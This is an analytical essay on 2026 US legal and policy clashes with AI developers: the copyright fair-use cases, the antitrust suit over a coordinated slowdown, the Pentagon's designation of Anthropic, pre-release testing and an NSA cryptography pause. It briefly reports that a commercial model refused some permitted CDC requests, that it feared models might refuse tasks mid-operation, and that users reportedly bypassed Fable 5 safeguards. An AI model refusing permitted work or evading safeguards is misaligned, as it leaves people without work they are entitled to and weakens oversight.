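A federal court in Manhattan is hearing a group of copyright suits against OpenAI by The New York Times, other publishers and book authors. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's views on a case between other parties. The government can file one without the judge's permission, and the judge does not have to follow it. OpenAI had asked officials in 2025 to comment on such lawsuits, but that does not prove its request led to the filing.

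In the text, published in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the Justice Department separated three stages of building and using a language model: collecting and storing a huge number of works, training the model on them, and letting people use the model to produce text. The department defended only the training. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, it left open whether developers can lawfully acquire and store the works, and whether a model infringes when it reproduces an article.

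The department argued that the armed forces and intelligence agencies will need AI for work such as analysing intelligence and choosing targets, and that foreign adversaries want the same abilities. It therefore took the handicap view that a legal rule that makes it much harder to build an AI industry in the United States would threaten national security and help adversaries who face no such rule.

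The department's argument is weakest where it connects copyright to military strength. The department cited a 2022 warning by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that failing to adopt and integrate AI could hinder national security. But an army can fail to adopt AI for many reasons unrelated to copyright, and it can buy a model from a company that pays for its data. The department did not estimate what licences would cost or how much delay they would cause when it set out the government's interest in the case.

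In a footnote, the department took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible or whether paying for licences would be an "existential threat" to the American AI industry. It said that payment would at least hamper innovation and disadvantage American companies against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. OpenAI had made a stronger claim in 2025, when it wrote that the AI race would be effectively over without fair use.

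The department also argued that requiring licences could hurt competition at home, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that much of the money would go to old media companies with large archives. The concern about competition is reasonable, since a new company might have to pay for a library of text before it had any customers. But a fee that rose with a developer's revenue would reduce the problem without making the text free. In March 2026, the White House had encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, while suggesting that the legislation should not address when developers need a licence.

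### Whether training is fair use

The department argued, as Hwang and Levine had, that training is already lawful as fair use, so a ruling for OpenAI would not suspend any legal limit. It did not ask the judge to make an exception to copyright law for security reasons.

The copyright statute lists four factors for judges to consider, and the department focused on two. One is the purpose of the copying. A journalist writes an article to inform or entertain readers, whereas a developer copies it so that a model can learn statistical relationships between words. The judge in the Anthropic case had called this kind of use "spectacularly" transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the original. The department also relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision that let Google copy some of Oracle's computer code so that programmers could use familiar skills on a new smartphone system.

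The other factor is harm to the market for the original work. The department argued that training alone cannot replace an article because it does not make any article available to the public. A model may later produce text that competes with an article for readers, but under this argument that harm counts only if the model has copied the article's protected expression, since copyright does not cover facts, ideas or style.

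The judge in the Meta case had taken a broader view of market harm, and the department called the judge's analysis "deeply flawed". According to IPWatchdog, the department gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to study how the sentences worked. The department argued that, under the judge's reasoning, Didion could have owed Hemingway money whenever her later writing competed in the literary market.

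The analogy supports the claim that learning from a work is different from copying it for readers, but it is less convincing about the scale of the harm. Didion wrote a modest number of books over a long career, while a model can help millions of people produce competing text in seconds. The judge in the Meta case had worried about this difference.

Security can still influence the fair-use ruling because judges may consider the public benefits of copying when they assess market harm. The department listed national security officials, along with writers, researchers and journalists, as people whom language models can help. A judge could therefore give weight to defence, as in the navy's sonar case. But only the benefit that comes from unlicensed copying is relevant. If developers would have built much the same models after paying for the text, the models' military value would have little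 bearing on whether the copying was fair.

### The publishers' case

The New York Times, which sued in December 2023, and the other publishers dispute the department's account of both factors. They argue that developers want professional journalism because it is well written and reliable, so the copying exploits the expression that copyright protects. They also object to considering training separately from outputs. A developer trains a model to sell its answers, and some of those answers can replace a visit to a newspaper's website.

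Publishers also point out that they already sell licences to AI companies, so unpaid copying costs them money they could have earned. The department acknowledged these sales in its footnote but described them as agreements for special access to material such as live news and articles behind a paywall. It thinks such agreements can continue even if ordinary training is free. The objection to counting lost licence fees as harm is that the reasoning can be circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if training without paying is unlawful.

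Like the Copyright Alliance, the department acknowledged that judges must decide fair use case by case. But it asked the judge to reject "any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. That request is difficult to reconcile with a case-by-case approach, because it would cover developers with different products, sources and effects on the market.

The publishers can respond to the security argument that developers can comply with copyright law by paying for works, without stopping development. The judge in the Meta case dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would halt the technology. He wrote that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed.

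The court in Manhattan had apparently not ruled on fair use by early December 2026. The appeals court ruling against Ross Intelligence does not bind the Manhattan court, and OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is different from Ross's search engine.

### Who would pay for the copying

In another footnote to the statement, the department addressed Section 1498, the law that makes the United States pay for a contractor's infringement. It wrote that it was not claiming that the government had authorised or consented to the conduct in the lawsuits, or that any of that conduct was for the benefit of the United States within the meaning of that law.

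The disclaimer is probably sound, since OpenAI trained its models to sell to the public. But the footnote also means that the government is invoking the national interest in OpenAI's training without offering to pay for it. In 1918, the navy accepted that patent owners could claim compensation from public funds. In the OpenAI cases, the cost of unlicensed training will fall on the publishers if OpenAI wins and on OpenAI if it loses, with no contribution from taxpayers.

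The table shows how large the cost could be in principle if publishers and authors asserted rights in 10.8 million works. It applies the statutory damages that Hwang and Levine cited and the rate in Anthropic's settlement.

| Amount for each work | Total for 10.8 million works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $8.1 billion |
| $3,000, roughly the rate in Anthropic's settlement | $32.4 billion |
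| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $324 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $1.62 trillion |

These totals are not forecasts. If training is fair use, developers owe nothing for it. If it is not, owners can generally claim these sums only for works they registered with the Copyright Office in time, and a judge or jury can choose any amount in the range. The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a court applied that rule to newspaper articles and each issue contained 200 of them, 10.8 million articles would count as 54,000 works, and the range would be $40.5 million to $8.1 billion.

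Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, to settle with authors, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the authors. They had sued over books from pirated libraries, so the payment is not a market price for training. A book is also likely to be worth more than a news article. The settlement also shows that a ruling for OpenAI on training would not protect it from every claim, because developers can be sued over how they acquired their copies, which the Justice Department did not defend.

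The statement gives the escape view some support. The government backed a result that OpenAI had sought, justified it partly by rivalry with other countries, and did not propose an end date or any payment to authors. A fair-use ruling would not expire if that rivalry ended. But if the department is right about fair use, the law already allowed the training, and developers are not escaping it. The best evidence for the escape view would be a ruling that training failed the ordinary fair-use test but was excused because of national security.

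The statement gives the handicap view official support but little evidence, because the department did not claim to know whether licences would do serious damage. It supports the control view even less. The department asked OpenAI for nothing in return, and the government could not revive the publishers' claims if the company later displeased it. A later administration could advise courts differently, but that is a weak form of control.

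### The request to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to coordinate on slowing development and to put more work into safety. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Amodei warned AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, causing billions of dollars in damage.

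A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to competitors that do not. Senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. An agreement to slow down together could remove some of this pressure, because no participant would gain by continuing at full speed. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could do that.

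Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei thought officials did not need to take part but would have to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

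The waiver Amodei described would have involved less supervision than the antitrust immunity of the Second World War. The wartime certificates covered only specific actions that an official had requested or approved in writing. The immunity was also intended mainly to help companies produce more. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would restrict output, which is what antitrust law most often tries to prevent.

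Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, which makes it attractive for measures that might fail by themselves. The navy had used its spending bills in a similar way during the First World War. But the AI exemption was not law when Amodei published his essay. Even in a defence bill, it would not have made a slowdown an obvious defence measure, because many supporters of a strong defence want American AI to develop faster.

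### The objections in Washington

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, responded on 15 September. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies by creating barriers to new ones, and that the exemption would increase that danger.

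To illustrate Ferguson's point, suppose a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay, but a new one with $20 million cannot. If the government then lets the remaining large companies coordinate their plans, customers may face fewer developers and less competition between them. The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the largest companies. It also does not refute Amodei's warning, because a company can profit from a safety measure that the public needs.

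The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Law360 says the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked for something narrower. The difference matters because letting companies compare safety tests is much less dangerous to competition than letting them agree on when to release new models.

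Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also opposed an exemption. He said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies permission to collaborate, because they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Huamani notes that the Trump administration wanted American developers to outpace Chinese ones.

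Foreign rivalry can therefore be a reason to refuse relief as well as to grant it. In the copyright cases, the government argued that American companies needed relief from burdens that foreign developers did not face. In the antitrust dispute, the companies wanted an exemption so that they could slow down, while Chinese developers would be free to continue. Someone who cared mainly about staying ahead of China could consistently support OpenAI on copyright and oppose the antitrust exemption. But Ferguson's stated objection was about competition within the United States, so rivalry with China does not explain all of the resistance.

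Amodei's warning was also a security claim, because an AI agent that can shut down the internet endangers the country no matter who built it. The dispute was partly about whether defeat by a foreign competitor or harm from the technology itself was the more urgent threat. It was also about whether companies could be trusted to judge the danger when they might gain from the remedy.

### Buist v. Anthropic

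On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, in federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs are from Florida and California, pay for at least one of the companies' chatbots and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

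*Buist v. Anthropic* is unusual because the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Their complaint contains no secret meetings or internal emails, which are often central to antitrust cases. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

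Stan explains that the plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and understood the legal risk. The plaintiffs treat OpenAI's decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent. If courts accepted that reasoning, lawyers might advise companies not to ask in public whether cooperation was lawful, and officials would then know less about such cooperation.

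The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. A chief executive can support a slower pace in general without promising to delay any particular model. OpenAI's confirmation that it was working with two competitors is better evidence of contact, but the companies could have been discussing security tests rather than release dates. A court would need to know what each company had committed to do and whether it would have done the same alone.

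The loss would also be hard to measure. Suppose an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less for six months. Each subscriber would lose $12, which antitrust law would triple to $36, or $360 million for ten million subscribers. But nobody can observe the chatbot the company would have offered without the agreement, and the agreement might also have benefited subscribers by making the chatbot safer.

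The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could stop the companies from coordinating even if the government approved of their aims. The court had apparently not ruled in the case by early December 2026.

### What antitrust law already permits

Many antitrust specialists think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents anonymous answers from experts whom the business lobby group asked about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought government guidance would help. The Chamber chose the experts and did not report how many replied, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

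Courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which compares their benefits and harms to competition. Developers could probably share information about a dangerous flaw, agree on a common test or set up an independent body to write safety standards. A company with doubts can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing options give AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

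Government enforcers had not ruled out such cooperation. A senior American official said that they needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is consistent with Ferguson's suspicion of an exemption, because an official can consider a specific plan without wanting to exempt all future ones.

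The case for relying on existing law is weaker when the companies want to agree on the pace of development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's experts cited the case as a reason why officials may be unable to justify a loss of competition on safety grounds. Companies that agreed to delay models because competition makes development too fast would seem to be making a troublingly similar argument to the engineers'.

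A business review letter also gives limited protection. Like Attorney General Jackson's letters in 1941, it does not stop a customer from suing, and the Justice Department can change its mind. *Buist* shows that AI developers face this risk. A company might reasonably want Congress to protect a specific safety plan even if the government did not intend to challenge it.

Congress could provide partial antitrust protection without granting immunity. An existing law on joint research and standard-setting lets groups that notify the government limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages, and requires courts to judge the covered activities under the rule of reason. A similar law for safety testing would still let injured customers sue. It would not necessarily protect an agreement about release dates, which is the kind of cooperation most likely to harm competition.

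One of the Chamber's experts preferred direct regulation of developers. If Congress required every large developer to pass a test before releasing a model, each could comply without an agreement with its rivals. Public officials would then decide how much delay was justified and could change the rule later. This would answer much of the objection about private collusion, although Ferguson's concern about barriers to new companies would remain. Passing such a law would also take time, and Amodei had warned of serious danger within months.

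One of the experts who opposed a statutory exemption also made an argument that fits the wartime record: technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. The flexibility of guidance makes it easier to restore ordinary competition, but makes the protection less reliable for a company planning a long project. A statute that covered named activities and expired on a fixed date would be a compromise, as long as Congress did not simply renew it.

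The antitrust dispute complicates the escape view. Developers asked for relief and met resistance from the president's party and the FTC's chair, so powerful companies' security claims do not always succeed. But Ferguson and Hawley argued, much like supporters of the escape view, that companies can use a public danger to obtain a private advantage, though the danger in this case was unsafe AI rather than competition with China.

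Supporters of the handicap view would keep antitrust law in this case because it discourages American developers from slowing down together. Their position is therefore better understood as a preference for speed than as a general objection to legal limits. They could still support antitrust immunity for companies that wanted to pool chips or research to move faster, and that immunity would raise many of the same risks to competition.

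The evidence for the control view is mixed. By refusing to grant a clear exemption, officials keep the power to decide later whether a particular collaboration was unlawful, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with them. But officials do not control *Buist*, which the plaintiffs can continue without the administration's approval. A judge could order the companies to stop coordinating or allow them to continue, whatever the administration wants.

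## Security powers used against AI developers

In the copyright and antitrust disputes, AI companies asked for relief from the law. In 2026, American officials also used security powers against the companies. They cut Anthropic off from military business, restricted access to two of its models, and reportedly asked three developers to pause research on breaking codes. These cases directly test the control view, which holds that security claims mostly bind companies to the state.

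### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat those two restrictions as a danger. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

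In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

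The dispute over surveillance shows why the word "lawful" mattered so much. Suppose an agency may legally buy Americans' location records, and no law stops it from using AI to turn them into a profile of every resident. The Pentagon's clause would let the agency use Claude for this, which Anthropic's terms prohibit. Congress and the courts have a better claim than a company to set the limit, but they may take years to do so.

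The Pentagon was trying to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on the government, rather than suspend legal limits on Anthropic. These restrictions were much weaker than a law. The court called them "a purely contractual limit", since the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. If officials broke the terms, Anthropic could object or try to end the arrangement, but the people under surveillance would probably have had no claim under the contract. Anthropic could also change its mind about the restrictions. A statute would bind the government whichever developer supplied the model, and only Congress could repeal it.

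### Essential supplier or security risk

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's other suppliers. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

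Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Under the act's main power, the government can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other orders. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine or prison. For example, a steel mill that receives a defence order for armour plate must make the plate before filling a carmaker's earlier order. The government still pays for what it buys. The act also lets the government direct how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.

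It is less clear that officials could have used the act to rewrite Anthropic's terms. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model with one part of the contract removed. No court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

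The act also protects companies from liability for damages caused by obeying an order under it. If the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to supply Claude for a use that injured someone, the victim might have been unable to sue the company. Such an order could give the state more control over a developer while freeing the developer from an obligation to the public.

On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and then designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

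Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. Section 4713 of the law on public contracts, which Congress added in 2018, concerns similar acts by "any person". Companies must challenge a section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases at once.

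### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into models the military was already using. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

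The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostile statements to the press. Lin held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misused the statute. The officials' own conduct also made a fear of sabotage hard to believe, because Hegseth had just proposed treating the company as essential and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it after the ban. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

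The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to pause the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during an active conflict. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

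On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the government had stretched the act's definition of a supply chain risk too far.

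Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the disagreement, since "any person" covers an American company more easily than "an adversary" does. But both laws are chiefly about sabotage and manipulation, and openly telling the Pentagon which uses it would not allow, as Anthropic did, does not look like sabotage.

The courts also disagreed about the technical danger. According to Lin, the monitoring tool in the government version of Claude could not block a request or change the model's behaviour, so the contract's restrictions could not have shut Claude down during a mission. A model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's concern is therefore real, but it applies to other developers'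 models too.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful operations. This is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker one for a designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out.

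Neither dispute is over. The government appealed Lin's earlier order, from March, to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

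The designations rest on separate statutes, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not remove the one that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advises contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might stop using them even for civilian work that the designation does not cover, which would extend the punishment without any further order.

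### Voluntary testing before release

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days so that officials can look for dangerous hacking abilities and other security problems. The order says that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

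The NSA runs the classified tests that determine which models the programme covers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the public may never see the criteria. A developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered, according to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* in the newsletter hightechir. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models, so participation can be worth money.

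Ten days after the order, the government stopped a release without a licensing rule. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, after giving officials a preview. Reports then appeared that users could get around the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

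The law firm HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. It concludes that the threat of such controls makes staying out of the voluntary programme risky. But Anthropic had cooperated before the release and still lost access to its market, so taking part does not seem to offer much protection.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for the programme in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) also calls it de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal website Lawfare, and asks which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.

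No published rule makes it illegal to release a model without the government's approval, so that approval is not a licence in the usual sense. Still, a developer that expects an export ban may wait for approval anyway. There is some evidence that this already happens. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether they were dangerous.

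Officials and presumably the participating developers can see the framework, but the public cannot. It is also hard to challenge, because a developer that agrees to delay a model has no order to appeal. A developer can contest a formal export control, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, which leaves a few narrower arguments, such as constitutional ones. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models, filed a lawsuit.

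Only the executive branch can enforce the framework. If officials approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could not cite a published standard that the developer had failed to meet.

There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer, and detailed results might show attackers which model to use. But officials could protect the test questions and still publish the deadlines, the name of the deciding agency, and a way to appeal. Critics with different priorities want a more formal system. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models and that the country needs the kind of licensing body the order disclaims. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to define each agency's role in law and wants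 a civilian testing centre to lead the evaluations.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. While testing models before release, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that some of the mathematics behind internet encryption was weaker than people had thought. The companies told the government, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move quickly to newer forms of encryption.

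The next day The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, added that Google had also paused at the agency's request. Its anonymous sources said that Google's work nearly stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied.

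On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to their findings, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. However, they cited with approval the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, a view that is hard to reconcile with enthusiasm for a pause.

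The government has a strong case for caution. Broken encryption could expose bank accounts, medical files and military messages, and organisations need years to replace their encryption. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make decisions about such research.

Critics doubt that a pause by American companies can keep the mathematics secret. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working at the same pace, they would close about two thirds of that gap during a two-month pause. The 90-day figure is for AI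 models in general, so the gap in codebreaking could be larger or smaller.

The request differs in several ways from a formal secrecy order on an invention.

| | Secrecy order | The reported NSA request |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application | The research itself |
| Legal basis | Invention Secrecy Act | None made public |
| Term | One year, renewable | No end date reported |
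| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | No known procedure |
| Compensation | A right to claim, with few successes | None reported |
| Penalty for refusal | Loss of the patent, a fine or prison | None reported |

A company can legally refuse a request, unlike a formal order, but it might hesitate to refuse a government that can restrict its models' release at 90 minutes' notice. A formal order at least gives an inventor something definite to contest. A company that pauses voluntarily would also find it even harder than an inventor would to claim that the government owed it anything.

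The informal request may become a formal rule. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering one rule that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and another that would give the agency the first look at significant findings. Some foreign researchers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Davida had warned decades earlier that voluntary review of cryptography papers could become compulsory, and these proposals make that worry seem reasonable.

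### Accountable to the public or to the executive

A company is accountable to the public if people outside the government can find out what it did, hold it to a known rule and get a remedy. The release framework and the cryptography request both make developers answer to officials, but neither lets the public do any of these things.

The public can still benefit from secret talks between AI companies and the government. Because the companies reported what they had found, the NSA could warn everyone to upgrade their encryption before an attacker made the same discovery. VandeHei, though uneasy about the secrecy, called the government's handling of the problem "smart, proactive thinking". The officials involved also answer to an elected president, and Congress can question them. But Congress and voters cannot judge decisions they do not know about, and by VandeHei's account these talks stayed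 secret for months.

The public learned most about the harshest measure, the designation of Anthropic, because the company's lawsuit made public the contract terms, the emails between the two sides and the government's short memorandum. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in 18 days, whereas the designation was still in court nine months later. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for a developer, but a settlement produces no ruling on whether the government acted lawfully, so it does little to restrain officials the next time.

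The "all lawful uses" clause would have made Anthropic more accountable to the Pentagon without benefiting the people its model might help surveil. Anthropic's own restrictions did not make it accountable to the public either, since no voter chose them and the company could withdraw them. But they did add an obstacle to mass surveillance, and the government punished the company for keeping them.

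The control view is therefore right about how much pressure officials can apply, but it can overstate how well that pressure works. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, won in one court and had a product that the government still wanted. The cases are also compatible with the escape view, because a developer can take on more obligations to officials while owing less to authors. In September the Justice Department backed OpenAI against the publishers, and within three months the NSA had reportedly persuaded the same company to pause part of its research.

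## How AI accountability laws handle security claims

In 2026, officials mostly put pressure on AI developers through laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Fewer laws were written specifically to make developers disclose what they do, submit to checks and answer for harm. California, New York and Illinois have such laws for the largest developers, and the European Union has its AI Act. Security claims can weaken these laws before anyone enforces them, because Congress can cite security to preempt a state law and legislators can cite it to write a military exemption into a new one.

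### Attempts to preempt state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. President Trump wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." The second attempt failed too. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that such proposals had drawn criticism from both parties and some governors.

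Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" but does not name China. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with defence.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states. That argument has been harder to make since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork despite its effects on farmers in other states.

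The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It directed other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws while they received the funds. A state that accepted a five-year grant on those terms would suspend its own law for five years without a vote in Congress.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI law. Before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits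 may not have been the main reason for the change.

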